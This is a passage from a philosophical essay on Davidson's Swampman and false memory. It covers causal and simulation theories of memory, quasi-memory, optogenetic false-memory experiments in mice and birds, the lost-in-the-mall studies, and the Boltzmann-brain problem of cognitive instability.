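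The last row matters because touch accounts for most of the total. Knight reduces sight from about 50 million raw bits per frame to 25,000, and hearing from 25,600 to 320, because much of the raw signal is redundant or imperceptible. He makes no such reduction for touch, although neighbouring patches of skin under a shirt usually feel much the same. His final step for sight and hearing is to divide by ten to allow for further redundancy. If he applied just this step to touch, the requirement would fall to less than half the capacity.

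By his figures, the requirement grows steadily with age and would reach the brain's capacity at about 30. Even if we accept all these figures, the argument has the odd consequence that a 25-year-old's brain could be a digital computer but a 40-year-old's could not.

Knight offers three explanations for the shortfall. The brain may not produce consciousness by itself, it may use non-classical mechanisms, or scientists may have greatly underestimated its capacity. He leaves out the most ordinary one, that the brain doesn't keep everything.

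### A past in two digits

Knight replies that it makes no difference whether the person remembers the earlier frames. If her tenth experience depends even slightly on the nine frames before it and on their order, specifying it takes at least ten frames' worth of bits. He compares this to the last scene of a film, which affects viewers as it does because of earlier scenes they may be unable to recall.

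A *checksum* shows what is wrong with this. It is a short number that computers calculate from a longer list to detect errors. A simple checksum starts at 0. For each digit in the list, we multiply the running number by 3, add the digit, and keep only the last two digits of the result. The list 4, 7, 2 gives 4, then 19, then 59. If we swap the first two digits, we get 7, then 25, then 77. If we change the 4 to a 5 in the original list, we get 5, then 22, then 68.

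Changing any one digit in a list always changes the final result, and so does swapping two neighbouring digits that differ. This holds even for a list of a billion entries, because multiplying by 3 never turns two different two-digit endings into the same one. The result therefore depends on every entry and their order, but never has more than two digits. Similarly, a viewer's experience of the last scene could depend on the whole film without the viewer's brain containing the film.

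In the same checksum, two different pasts can lead to the same present state. The list 5, 4, 2 gives 5, then 19, then 59, which is also the final result for 4, 7, 2. There are a thousand lists of three digits but only a hundred possible results, so many lists have to share a result.

Knight's figure is right only if every different history leads to a different conscious state, because only then would a state take as many bits to specify as its whole history. This is a much stronger claim than that conscious states depend on the past, and it is roughly what he tried to prove in 2019. Because he assumes this in the calculation, the calculation can't be independent evidence for it.

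His numbers even suggest the opposite. If a lifetime of frames amounts to 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits and the brain's connections can hold only 2.8 × 10¹⁵, there are far more possible lifetimes than possible settings of those connections. Many different lifetimes would therefore have to leave a brain with the same settings. Knight could answer that the conscious states would still differ because they don't depend on the brain alone, but that brings back the difficulties with the escaped light.

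### Deep objects

Two pasts can lead to the same state without being equally likely. A brain full of detailed apparent memories almost certainly acquired them through experience, and a theory of Bennett's helps explain why.

Bennett's idea of *logical depth* starts from the thought that some objects contain evidence of a long and eventful history. To make this precise, *Complexity in the Universe* represents an object as a string of 0s and 1s and imagines monkeys typing random programs into a computer. Some of these programs print that string and stop. Short programs count for more because a monkey is more likely to type them. An object is "t deep with b bits confidence" if programs that finish within t steps contribute less than 1/2ᵇ of the total probability of producing it. When b is 20, that is less than about one in a million.

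A string of a million 1s is shallow, because a short program can print it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because the most likely program to produce it contains the whole record and prints it. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but they come from a short program that has to run for a long time, so they may well be deep. Bennett contrasts a fossil with a smashed pane of glass. The fragments of glass fit together in intricate ways, but a hammer can produce them in a moment. A fossil is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. Even an old rock can be shallow, though, if little has happened to it.

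Bennett proved that depth obeys a "slow growth law". Under this law, as he roughly describes it in a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In his example, the second law of thermodynamics would allow a flask of sterile nutrient to turn into a culture of bacteria, but without a bacterium to start from, it almost certainly won't.

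Lightning is fast and random, and Davidson's brain is presumably very deep. The slow growth law therefore makes Swampman extremely improbable, as Davidson already assumed in his story, but not impossible. Bennett says that the evidence inside an object supports "no absolutely certain assertions" about its origin, only assertions at some level of statistical confidence. In his 2018 slides, he accepts even the extreme case, in which a structure that seems to have had a long history is really an unlikely thermal fluctuation.

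Depth is also weak evidence about *whose* history an object reflects, because copying an object hardly changes its depth. A flask full of bacteria is only slightly deeper than the single bacterium they grew from. If a machine built a replica of Davidson from a scan, the replica would be about as deep as Davidson. Its depth would be good evidence that somebody had lived a long life, but that person would be Davidson, and the replica might be an hour old.

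Evidence of a history can also fade. Bennett illustrates this with a simulated world, a row of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The rule is reversible, so the complete state of the row always determines everything that happened earlier. A small irregularity at the start spreads into a complicated pattern. In his 2009 slides, Bennett marks two pieces of this pattern, and only the larger one contains enough evidence to infer the whole history. After an enormously long time, even the whole row looks random. Retracing its real history would then require the exact number of steps since the start, and that number takes about as many bits as the row itself.

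In this little world, two different pasts of the whole never lead to the same present state, but the present state of a small enough piece is compatible with many pasts. Brains are small pieces of our world, though they are unusually good at keeping records. Whether a brain keeps enough of them to single out one past, including details like which letter flashed on a screen on Tuesday, depends on how it stores and loses information. Neuroscientists are better placed to find that out than anyone reasoning from the general laws of quantum mechanics.

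## Can there be a memory without the experience?

Davidson denied that Swampman remembers the house, and few philosophers disagree, because people normally use "remember" only for things that happened. If a woman says she remembers locking the door and then finds it open, she says she only thought she remembered. "Know" works the same way, since nobody knows that Paris is in Spain, however sure they feel. But the woman's correction doesn't change what was in her mind. She may have had as clear an image of the key turning as somebody who did lock the door.

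In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker describes a further requirement, which he calls the *previous awareness condition*. Under this condition, a person remembers an event only if she was aware of it when it occurred. People who were at school in 1963 may say they remember Kennedy's assassination, but most of them remember only hearing the news. Shoemaker asks whether the condition reflects anything more than how we use the word "remember". If it doesn't, Swampman might have states that are just as informative as memories but that we call something else.

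### A farmyard from childhood

In their 1966 paper "Remembering", C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher offered an account of what the earlier experience contributes to a memory. In one of their examples, someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene. He paints a detailed farmyard, down to the shape of the house and the people's clothes, and believes he is making it all up. His parents recognize it as a farmyard he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher thought he was remembering the farmyard without knowing it.

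The likeness alone doesn't support that conclusion, because an equally good likeness would be a coincidence if seeing the farmyard had had no influence on the picture. They argued that the painting is a case of remembering because the childhood sight helped to cause it. The example also shows that someone can remember something without seeming to remember it. Swampman is the reverse case, since he seems to remember something that never happened to him.

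According to Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, this causal theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009) quote its three conditions in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. To remember a car accident, a woman must now represent it accurately, within certain limits, she must have observed it, and her experience of it must have produced a state or series of states in her that helps to produce her present representation.

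Not every causal link between an experience and a later description makes the description a memory. In another of Martin and Deutscher's cases, Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident then wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray tells him the story, and Kent can describe the first accident again. His original experience helped cause this description, since Gray got the story from him, but Kent is only repeating what Gray said. Martin and Deutscher therefore required a *memory trace*, a lasting state that the experience leaves behind and whose structure corresponds to what the person experienced.

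It doesn't matter much where the memory trace is. A student who can't remember chemistry formulae pricks them into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during the exam. The whole causal chain stays within his body, yet he remembers only what he wrote on his palm, not what he read in the book. Martin and Deutscher also imagine creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember things only while connected to it. They don't consult the box as the student consults his palm, so they remember as we do, even though part of the chain lies outside their bodies.

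Swampman's brain contains a structure just like the trace that the stove left in Davidson's. But wind can carve a hollow exactly like a footprint in sand where nobody has stepped. Swampman never observed the stove, and no experience of it produced his present state, so on the causal theory he doesn't remember it. The theory leaves open how things seem to him, and the painter's case suggests that this is largely separate from whether he remembers.

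Bertrand Russell's theory of *mnemic causation* holds that a past experience can directly cause a later act of recall, across the gap in time, without a memory trace. If Davidson's recollections came partly from the past itself, and not just from the present condition of his brain, Swampman might not seem to remember anything, even with a copy of that brain. The philosopher Sven Bernecker argues against Russell that memory requires traces. Russell's theory would also have trouble explaining the artificial memories that scientists have since produced in mice, because those mice had no past experience that could have caused them.

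A more pressing objection to the causal theory comes from the science of memory. Critics point out, as Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, that several past experiences can shape a single trace. If Davidson burned his hand on two stoves and one trace contains something of both, it is hard to say which burn he remembers. Sutton and Windhorst raise the related difficulty that people partly reconstruct the past when they recall it, so there may be no clear limit to how inaccurate a representation can be and still count as a memory. These problems concern which event someone remembers, and they don't help Swampman, because a trace shaped by many experiences still differs from one shaped by none.

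### Memory with the owner left out

Shoemaker introduces *quasi-memory* to test whether the previous awareness condition is only a matter of words. Quasi-memory is like memory, except that it only requires someone to have been aware of the event, not necessarily the person who has it.

Shoemaker first supposes that a quasi-memory only has to match somebody's past experience. Swampman's image of the stove happens to match what Davidson experienced at age six, so by this standard Swampman quasi-remembers the burn.

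However, such a state would provide very little knowledge of the past. A woman who remembers an explosion in New York can be sure that it didn't happen in an exact replica of New York in a distant galaxy, because she has never been near one. Someone with only a matching quasi-memory can't rule out the replica, since the experience it matches could have been anyone's, anywhere. She couldn't even be sure that it matched one event rather than parts of several. Suppose she quasi-remembers a stone rolling down a hill. One person might have seen a stone roll down the top half of a hill, and another might have seen a different stone roll down the bottom half of a different hill. Her quasi-memory could match the two experiences in sequence even if no stone had ever rolled all the way down.

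This undermines the idea that a lucky match could make Swampman's image a memory of Davidson's stove. If another child burned a hand in an exactly similar kitchen, the image matches that child's experience just as well. The match doesn't single out Davidson's kitchen, which we think of because Davidson is in the story.

Shoemaker then adds that the earlier experience must cause the quasi-memory through a chain as much like the one in ordinary memory as possible. Lightning provides no such chain, so Swampman has no quasi-memories of this kind. A replica built from a scan might have them, but Shoemaker gives no general account of which causal chains qualify.

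The causal requirement makes quasi-memory informative again, because someone could in principle trace a quasi-memory to a particular place and time. It can even tell a person about her own past. Shoemaker imagines a world where blood stores memories, so that a transfusion brings a few recollections of the donor's life. A patient might recall someone else's wedding as if she had been the bride. She could still reasonably assume that most of what she recalled in this way had happened to her. Shoemaker says that if the donor's recollections outnumbered her own, the donor's life would be the main stream and hers only a tributary.

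### Jane and the white church

Parfit (1984) gave the best-known example of quasi-memory in *Reasons and Persons*. Jane agrees to have some of Paul's memory traces copied into her brain. When she regains consciousness, she seems to remember walking across a marble square, hearing pigeons and gulls, and looking over green water at a white church against a dark thundercloud. Jane has never been to Venice, but Paul has. Parfit thought that once she knew about the operation, she could reasonably conclude that she was quasi-remembering Paul's visit.

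Jane's state is harder to describe exactly. She seems to remember looking at a church herself, not just someone looking at it. If the content of her state includes that it was she who looked, the state misrepresents the past, and she has an illusion about herself rather than knowledge of Paul's trip. If we leave this out of the content, a critic may doubt that what remains is anything like a memory.

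The difficulty goes back to the eighteenth century, when Bishop Butler objected to John Locke's attempt to explain personal identity through memory. Butler argued that being conscious of one's identity with a past person presupposes that identity, as knowledge presupposes truth, so this consciousness can't be what makes one the same person. Quasi-memory could explain identity without this circularity, but only if we can define it by its match with a past experience and the causal chain connecting the two, without mentioning whose experience it was.

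Shoemaker distinguishes between recalling an action "from the inside" and "from the outside." Jane's state is of the first kind because it corresponds to the experience of whoever looked at the church, not to that of a bystander watching. We can say this without identifying the person who looked. But Jane's state lacks something that ordinary memory provides. If a man accurately remembers shouting, it makes no sense to ask whether he has mistaken somebody else for himself. Jane does have to ask whether she has made that mistake, and she might need evidence such as Paul's old plane tickets to find out.

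Some clinical evidence suggests that the sense of owning a memory is separable from the rest of it. Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a neurological patient who accurately remembered scenes from his past but had no sense that the memories were his. They propose that separate components of the mind supply a memory's content and its "mineness". If they are right, a description of the content needn't include an owner. But this is one patient, and the scenes came from his own life, unlike Jane, who feels that she owns memories of a past she never had.

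Marya Schechtman objects on different grounds. She thinks that what a memory is about depends partly on how it relates to a person's other thoughts. Perhaps the white church reminds Paul of a picture on his grandmother's biscuit tin. Jane never saw the tin, so she doesn't receive all of the memory's content. *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to Schechtman and others, rejects this view partly because of amnesia, presumably because patients can keep some memories after losing many of the thoughts connected to them. The reply favours *content externalism*, the view that content depends on a person's relations to her physical and social surroundings.

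If a memory's content depends on the thoughts around it, Swampman is better placed than Jane, because he has every brain state that surrounded the memory in Davidson. If it depends on relations to the world, Jane is better placed, because the copying connects her to Paul and, through him, to Venice, while nothing connects Swampman to the kitchen.

### Dropping the cause

Kourken Michaelian went further in his 2016 book *Mental Time Travel* by giving up the causal requirement. On his *simulation theory*, remembering is a kind of imagining. People picture last week's dinner with the same system they use to picture next week's, and it draws on information from many sources. Someone remembers an event if this system is working reliably and represents an event from her own past, even if it uses no trace of that event. A man could therefore remember his fifth birthday even if everything in his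 picture of it came from photographs, family stories and other birthdays.

Even on this theory, Swampman does not remember the burn. His apparent memories match real events without coming from them, but the theory requires a remembered event to belong to his own past, and the burn belongs to Davidson's. Swampman's system for picturing the past is also badly unreliable at first, because everything it produces about the years before the lightning is false of him.

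The question is harder when the events did happen to him. Suppose that Swampman has lived in the house for a year when lightning scrambles his brain. By another coincidence, it leaves him with apparent memories that match the whole year, though none of them comes from what happened. The causal theory implies that he remembers nothing. On the simulation theory, whether he remembers the year depends on what "reliable" means. If a system is reliable whenever most of what it produces is true, he does. If it must also be true that the system would have produced different results had the year gone differently, he doesn't, because the lightning would have left the same images anyway.

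The stricter reading seems better, because otherwise a stopped clock would be reliable for anyone who happened to look at the right time. But it is hard to see how a person's images could keep matching her past unless the past had some influence on them. So a simulation theorist who wants to exclude lucky coincidences may have to bring back some kind of causal link, though perhaps not a separate trace for every event.

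### Fear of the wrong box

Scientists have since produced simple versions of such cases in animals. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They used *optogenetics*, in which scientists make chosen nerve cells produce a light-sensitive protein and then switch those cells on with light from an implanted fibre. In these mice, a cell could start making the protein only if it was active while a certain drug was missing from the food, so the team could choose when to label active cells.

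1. The team withdrew the drug and let the mice explore box A. This labelled the cells that box A activated in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory.
2. The drug went back into the food, which prevented further labelling.
3. The next day, the mice received foot shocks in box B while light reactivated the cells from box A.
4. Over the following two days, the team put the mice back in box A and also in an unfamiliar box, C.

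Mice freeze when they are frightened. After the shocks, eight mice with the light-sensitive protein froze far more in box A than they had before, but no more than usual in box C. Six control mice without the protein went through the same procedure and didn't show the effect. In a second experiment, the mice also explored C before the shocks, so that both boxes were familiar. The 11 mice whose A cells were reactivated with light still froze only in A. Twelve mice without the protein and nine that had it but received no light didn't show the same fear. General nervousness about boxes therefore can't explain the result.

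The mice also responded in other ways as if the memory were real. Returning to A activated the amygdala, an area involved in fear, just as returning to B did. The mice froze less in B, where they had actually been shocked, than mice that had received no light, as if the false and genuine memories had competed. In a separate test, eight mice avoided a chamber after light had reactivated the cells associated with it while the mice were being shocked elsewhere.

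The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. About 30 per cent of the active cells there were the same in two different boxes, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus, so the cells reactivated by light may not have represented one box distinctly enough. The method has worked outside the dentate gyrus, though. *A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* reports that reactivating cells in that area, near the top of the brain, during a shock also made mice freeze in a box where they had received none.

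*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes a variation that resembles the painter's case. Mice explored a box when they were 17 days old, and mice normally forget what they experienced at that age. At 63 days, they received shocks somewhere else while light reactivated the cells that had been active in the first box. When they returned to that box, they froze. A trace from infancy that they could not ordinarily retrieve had evidently survived, and it could still affect their behavior as adults.

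In all these experiments, the false memory combined two real experiences, since the mice had explored the box and had received shocks. Their fear of box A depended on a trace that box A had left. Swampman's case is much more extreme because he has no past experiences that could have left traces.

### A smell and a song

Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, replaced both the smell and the shock by stimulating nerve cells directly. According to Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created*, they first gave mice shocks together with acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom. The mice learned to avoid the smell by moving to the other end of a chamber, which smelled of caraway. Then the team kept the real shock but replaced the odour with light that activated the nerve cells that respond to acetophenone. Finally, they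 replaced the shock as well, by stimulating a pathway that makes shocks unpleasant. These mice had experienced neither the smell nor the shock, yet they avoided acetophenone when they encountered it.

The controls make it unlikely that this was a side effect of the light. The mice learned only if they received the two kinds of stimulation together. In one version, the team stimulated a pathway involved in reward instead of the unpleasant one. Ten mice received the two kinds of stimulation together and sought out the odour, while ten others received them separately. The response was specific to that odour, and the artificial memory engaged many of the same circuits as a natural one. More recent experiments in *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* confirm part of the result. Mice that received light on acetophenone-sensitive circuits along with real food later preferred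 acetophenone to another odour, while mice without the light-sensitive protein had no preference.

On the causal theory, Vetere's mice don't remember smelling acetophenone, because they never had. Yet their fear seems to be *of* acetophenone, since that is what they run away from. Millikan and Papineau can explain this by the evolutionary history of the mouse's nose, which may have given the relevant cells the function of registering odours of this kind, whatever the mice themselves had smelled. So the mice lack part of the usual individual history but still have an evolutionary one, whereas Swampman has neither. An internalist would reply that the wiring of the nose is enough to make the fear about acetophenone, wherever that wiring came from. The experiment can't settle which view is right, because every mouse has an evolutionary history.

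Work on birds concerns a different sort of memory. A young male zebra finch memorizes his father's song, then practises for weeks until he can sing it. *How Does Memory Guide Learning?* (Zhao and Roberts, 2020) describes using light to activate a pathway from a hearing area of the brain to an area that controls singing. The birds had never had a tutor (UT Southwestern, *Implanted memories teach birds a song*, 2019), and the stimulation lasted two days (Optics and Photonics News, *Teaching Birds a Song—with Light*). Birds that received long pulses grew up to sing unusually long syllables, and those that received short pulses sang unusually short ones.

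*Finding the Engram*, a dissertation on these experiments, adds that birds given both the light and a live tutor followed the light's timing and learned nothing from the tutor. Destroying cells in the pathway before tutoring prevented the birds from learning, but destroying them afterwards made no difference, so the brain must store the memory elsewhere. Todd Roberts, who led the research, said that the light taught the birds "just the duration of syllables", and not the rest of the song they would learn from a father.

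A finch's memory of how to sing isn't a record of an event, so the lack of a tutor doesn't make it false. The same seems true of Swampman's skills. If he gets on Davidson's bicycle and rides off, his balance is real even though he has never practised. A missing past matters more when someone claims that a particular event happened.

### Lost in the mall

These animals can't tell us what their memories were like, but people can describe theirs. In 1995 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short descriptions of four events from their childhood, based on interviews with a relative. Three of the events were real, but the researchers had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall or a similar place at about age five. Seven of the 24 said they remembered the made-up event fully or in part, and six still did in later interviews.

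Critics have questioned how much of this was false memory. Many children get lost at some time, and a relative may not know or may have forgotten, so some participants could have been recalling a real incident and attaching it to the wrong place. In 1997 Kathy Pezdek and colleagues suggested two false events to each of 20 people. Three accepted that they had got lost, but nobody accepted the less plausible suggestion, that they had had an enema. More recently, Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin re-examined the data from a larger repetition of the mall study. They argued that many of the people counted as having a false memory either recalled few of the suggested details or had really been lost at some point.

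These criticisms reduce the number of clear cases, but they probably don't eliminate them all, since people often misremember their own lives. They also suggest that false memories draw on real experiences. Someone who pictures herself crying beside an escalator has seen escalators and has probably lost sight of her mother at least once. Ramirez and colleagues speculate that some human false memories form much as they did in the mice, when a person recalls an old memory while something upsetting is happening and combines the two.

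### One experience or all of them

The mouse experiments, especially Vetere's, show that a memory-like state can exist without the experience that would normally produce it. This supports the internalist's claim that past events affect behaviour through the states they leave in the brain, since light can produce a similar state and the same behaviour follows. But the scientists measured behaviour, such as freezing, avoidance and singing. A mouse that avoids cherry blossom needn't have any image of a past shock or any sense that something once happened to it. Dretske could therefore accept all these results, and so could someone who thought that mice feel nothing.

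The scientists also didn't create a memory in a brain without a past. The mice had grown up, walked about and smelled other things, and the light became part of their history. Because the scientists altered brains that already existed, the experiments don't refute Knight's claim that nobody can install a false memory by creating a new conscious state.

Even if any single apparent memory can exist without its experience, it doesn't follow that all of them can. Similarly, any one runner in a race can finish behind the average time, but not all of them can. Davidson and the internalists would still disagree about whether a false memory of a mall requires some real contact with the world, or only the brain state that such contact leaves behind. A direct test would require assembling a mouse from scratch and seeing whether it ran from the smell of cherry blossom. Even that would not settle the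 disagreement, because both sides would expect the mouse to run.

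## Could a mind tell that its past never happened?

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell saw no contradiction in the idea that the whole world had come into existence five minutes earlier, complete with people who "remembered" lives that nobody had lived.

### Five minutes ago

Russell claimed only that this was logically possible. He didn't think anyone should take it seriously, but used it to make a point about memory. Everything that makes up a memory belief happens in the present, and there is "no logically necessary connection between events at different times". So the belief could be exactly the same even if there had never been a past.

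The five-minute hypothesis is that the world could have begun five minutes ago and that its inhabitants would have the same memory beliefs as we do. Davidson could accept the first claim and reject the second. On his view, people who had only just appeared would have no thoughts about a childhood, so they couldn't be mistaken about having had one.

Russell had once held a view that conflicts with the second claim. As Baldwin (2001) explains in *Russell on Memory*, Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* treats remembering as a direct relation between a person and a past event, so without the event there is no memory. King George IV "remembered" fighting at Waterloo, although he hadn't been there. Russell's answer was that the king's mind was in contact with something other than the battle, such as his own claims to have fought in it. A veteran of Waterloo would therefore have been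 in a different state from the king, though the king presumably couldn't tell that his own state wasn't a real memory.

In the 1960s, Norman Malcolm tried to show that the five-minute hypothesis was logically impossible, and James Cornman tried to show that it was possible. *On remembering an unreal past* (1966) examines their arguments and concludes that if people seem to remember certain events and there are records of those events, the events must have happened. If a "record" is by definition something that the event helped to produce, this is right, but only because of the definition, and the five-minute world would still contain diaries that looked like records. If anything that looks like a record counts as one, it is hard to see a contradiction, since lightning that could make a man could also make his diary.

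Another reply is that the case against memory is self-defeating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* notes that any evidence of memory's failures must come from memory. A woman who distrusts her memory because it misled her last week is relying on her memory of last week. Frise and McCain (2020), in *Forgetting memory skepticism*, add that nobody could have beliefs, even false ones, unless memory worked moderately well. To understand a long sentence, a reader has to remember the beginning until she reaches the end. They argue that memory generally gives us true beliefs *if* it starts with true ones. But they point out that Russell's people could have perfectly good memories in this sense, since their memories would be preserving false beliefs they had from the start.

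These replies don't rule the hypothesis out, but most people ignore it because they have no reason to believe it. Some theories in cosmology seem to give a reason to believe something similar.

### Brains out of empty space

After a gas has spread evenly through a sealed box, its molecules keep moving, and now and then a few more than usual gather in one corner. Larger departures from evenness are much rarer. But *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (Rovelli and Wolpert, 2024) explains that, given unlimited time, a system like this can in principle reach every possible arrangement. One of those arrangements is a brain exactly like yours, with all your apparent memories.

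A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain-like arrangement of matter that forms in this way. It would normally fall apart almost at once. Many writers define Boltzmann brains as conscious, but Saad leaves open whether they are, because we can't tell from physics alone which arrangements of matter are conscious.

The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the order we see around us might be an enormous fluctuation. But small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, and a lone brain with false memories of a universe requires a much smaller fluctuation than a universe does. If chance produced all the order there is, such brains should vastly outnumber people with real pasts.

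Most cosmologists instead think that our universe began in a highly ordered state, but the problem returns in the distant future. On the standard model, space expands faster and faster and becomes nearly empty. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, quote the physicist Sean Carroll's two conditions for the problem to arise. The universe must last forever, or at least much longer than 10^(10⁶⁶) years, and it must undergo random fluctuations that could create conscious observers. If both hold, ordinary observers exist only for a relatively short time near the beginning, while Boltzmann brains keep forming for as long as the universe lasts.

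Cosmologists still check their models for this. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) considers a universe that repeats the same cycle forever. To estimate the number of Boltzmann brains in a cycle, it multiplies the rate at which they form by the length of the cycle and the volume of space. It then requires fewer Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers, which limits how long a cycle can last.

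The reasoning from these numbers to your own situation goes roughly as follows, in Saad's account:

1. If one of these theories is true, almost every brain in the same internal state as yours is a Boltzmann brain.
2. Brains in the same internal state have the same experiences.
3. So almost all experiences just like yours belong to Boltzmann brains.
4. If you can't tell from the inside which of several situations you are in, you should consider each equally likely.
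5. So you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

For example, if there were 999 Boltzmann brains for every ordinary person in your state, your chance of being the ordinary person would be one in a thousand. The theories in question predict a far higher ratio. But physics provides only the first step of the argument. Step 2 is phenomenal internalism, and step 4 is a rule about belief that some philosophers reject.

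### Throwing away the telescope

Suppose an astronomer accepts one of these theories because of what telescopes have shown, and concludes that she is a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain has never used a telescope, and its apparent memories of doing astronomy arose by chance. She therefore loses her reason to believe the theory, and so her reason to think she is a Boltzmann brain. If she trusts her memories again, they support the theory, and she again concludes that she is a Boltzmann brain.

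Carroll calls this *cognitive instability*. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares the astronomer's conclusion to being sure it is 8:17 solely because of a clock you know displays random times. Many physicists and philosophers think a theory with such consequences is unacceptable, even if it fits all the observations.

Rovelli and Wolpert think the argument fails at an earlier step. It relies on the laws of physics, which describe how things change over time, so nobody could discover them from the state of the world at a single moment. We learn them from records such as notebooks, photographs and memories. If we trust these records, we can infer the laws, but we also have good evidence that we are not Boltzmann brains, whose records would be worthless. If we don't trust them, we can't infer the laws, so we have no reason to think that Boltzmann brains ever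 form.

Rovelli and Wolpert argue that someone who keeps the laws of physics but discards the records that support them is leaving out part of the evidence. They compare this to a murder case with two videos. One shows Bob, who has a motive, in John's house when John was shot, and the gun has Bob's fingerprints on it. The other shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. A jury that saw only the first video would convict Bob. Rovelli and Wolpert don't claim to have shown that you aren't a Boltzmann brain. They think you could be one in the same way that you could be a butterfly's dream, and that the possibility deserves about as much attention.

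Their reply explains why the argument shouldn't convince anyone that she is a Boltzmann brain, but it may not save the theories. People can reasonably use a source's own statements to discredit it. If a witness testifies that she was asleep during a robbery, jurors should ignore whatever else she says about it, even though they have only her word that she was asleep. Similarly, someone could start by trusting her records, find that they support a theory on which such records are almost always worthless, and conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

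### A label that discredits itself

Elga uses a similar case to show that the instability is an illusion. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, and then read on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have a reason to distrust it, but once you stop believing it, you seem to lose that reason.

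There is a stable answer, but it depends on what you believed before you read the label. Suppose you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could make you misread it. Then, even if you don't trust your eyes, you should be sure that you have taken Labelscramble, because otherwise you wouldn't have seen those words.

Now suppose that many other mishaps, such as a different drug, an eye problem or a labelling mistake, could just as easily have made you see the same words. You should conclude that something is wrong, but not be very confident in any one explanation. Finally, suppose you know that Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, while a mislabelled bottle always carries the label of some real drug. Being able to read the label is then overwhelming evidence that you have *not* taken Labelscramble.

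The last version may be the closest to our own situation. If Boltzmann brains form at random, most of their experiences are probably a jumble, and coherent experiences like yours would be extremely rare among them. Elga compares two hypotheses. On *SmallHuman*, the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains and you are an ordinary person. On *LargeBB*, the universe is large and you are a Boltzmann brain. If E is all your evidence, including the astronomy, Bayes's theorem gives

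P(SmallHuman|E) / P(LargeBB|E) = [P(E|SmallHuman) / P(E|LargeBB)] × [P(SmallHuman) / P(LargeBB)]

Suppose your evidence had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of arising if SmallHuman is true and a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance if LargeBB is true (these figures are invented). If you considered the hypotheses equally likely beforehand, you should now favour SmallHuman by 10³⁰ to 1.

Oddly, astronomical evidence for a large universe would then leave you confident that the universe is small. This happens only if you accept the equal-credence rule, under which you are almost certainly not an ordinary person in a large universe. If you reject the rule, you can believe both that the universe is large and that you are an ordinary person. Your reasoning is not circular in either case.

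Elga thinks there would be no instability even if LargeBB were better supported than every rival, including the hypotheses that you are insane or the victim of a conspiracy. You would believe LargeBB because it made your evidence much more likely than the other hypotheses did, and that reason doesn't depend on trusting your memories. But Elga considers it implausible that LargeBB would be the best-supported hypothesis.

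The model shows that a person can have a settled view about whether she is a Boltzmann brain, but not which view is correct. That depends partly on how rare orderly experiences are among random brains. Nobody has measured this, and Saad notes that nobody seems to have defined "orderly" precisely either. Waiting to see whether she survives another minute wouldn't settle the matter, even though most Boltzmann brains would fall apart in moments. At the end of the minute she would have only an apparent memory of having waited, and a brain that had just formed could have the same one.

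### If the brains feel nothing

Saad rejects step 2. If consciousness requires something outside the brain that Boltzmann brains lack, then they aren't conscious. Since you are conscious, you can conclude that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, however many of them there are. Critics of Dretske object that his theory implies Swampman feels no pain, but Saad sees an advantage in denying experience to accidental duplicates, because it allows cosmologists to ignore them.

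But a fluctuation can also produce a creature together with its surroundings, a region Saad calls a *Boltzmann bubble*. Theories on which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers generally predict that these *Boltzmann creatures* do too. Swampman would be a Boltzmann creature if the swamp had appeared with him.

If the bubble extends only two metres in each direction, Saad can still deny that the creature is conscious, because its senses aren't connected to its surroundings in the way standard theories of this kind require. But in a larger bubble, the creature could look around and pick things up. If this is enough for experience, the creature is conscious and nearly all its apparent memories are false.

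Saad could follow Dretske and require an evolutionary history for experience. Then only a bubble that covered a planet's surface and lasted millions of years could contain any experience. Its inhabitants would have real childhoods and ancestors, and many of their everyday beliefs might count as knowledge. But they would be wrong about what lay beyond the bubble, so they couldn't trust their astronomy. If nearly all conscious observers lived in such bubbles, we would have reason to doubt our own astronomy, and the threat of instability would return.

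To deal with this, Saad sketches a more radical theory, on which the physical state of the whole universe determines who has experiences. On this theory, the correct way to assign experiences to physical things is the one that best balances simplicity against how much conscious beings know. An assignment on which most conscious beings were deceived would give them too little knowledge, so the creatures in bubbles that are too small would have no experiences.

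Saad admits this is bizarre, but replies that physicists already accept laws that operate on the state of the whole universe. Saad also accepts that it would be a striking coincidence if the laws of consciousness protected astronomers from this problem. Rival solutions also involve unexplained coincidences. By one estimate, universes that began with as much order as ours make up only about one part in 10^(10¹²³) of the possibilities.

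There still seems to be little evidence for the radical theory apart from its convenience. The blue triangle puzzle gives some independent reason to deny experience to a lone brain, but not to a creature that can see its surroundings.

### Predicting instead of counting

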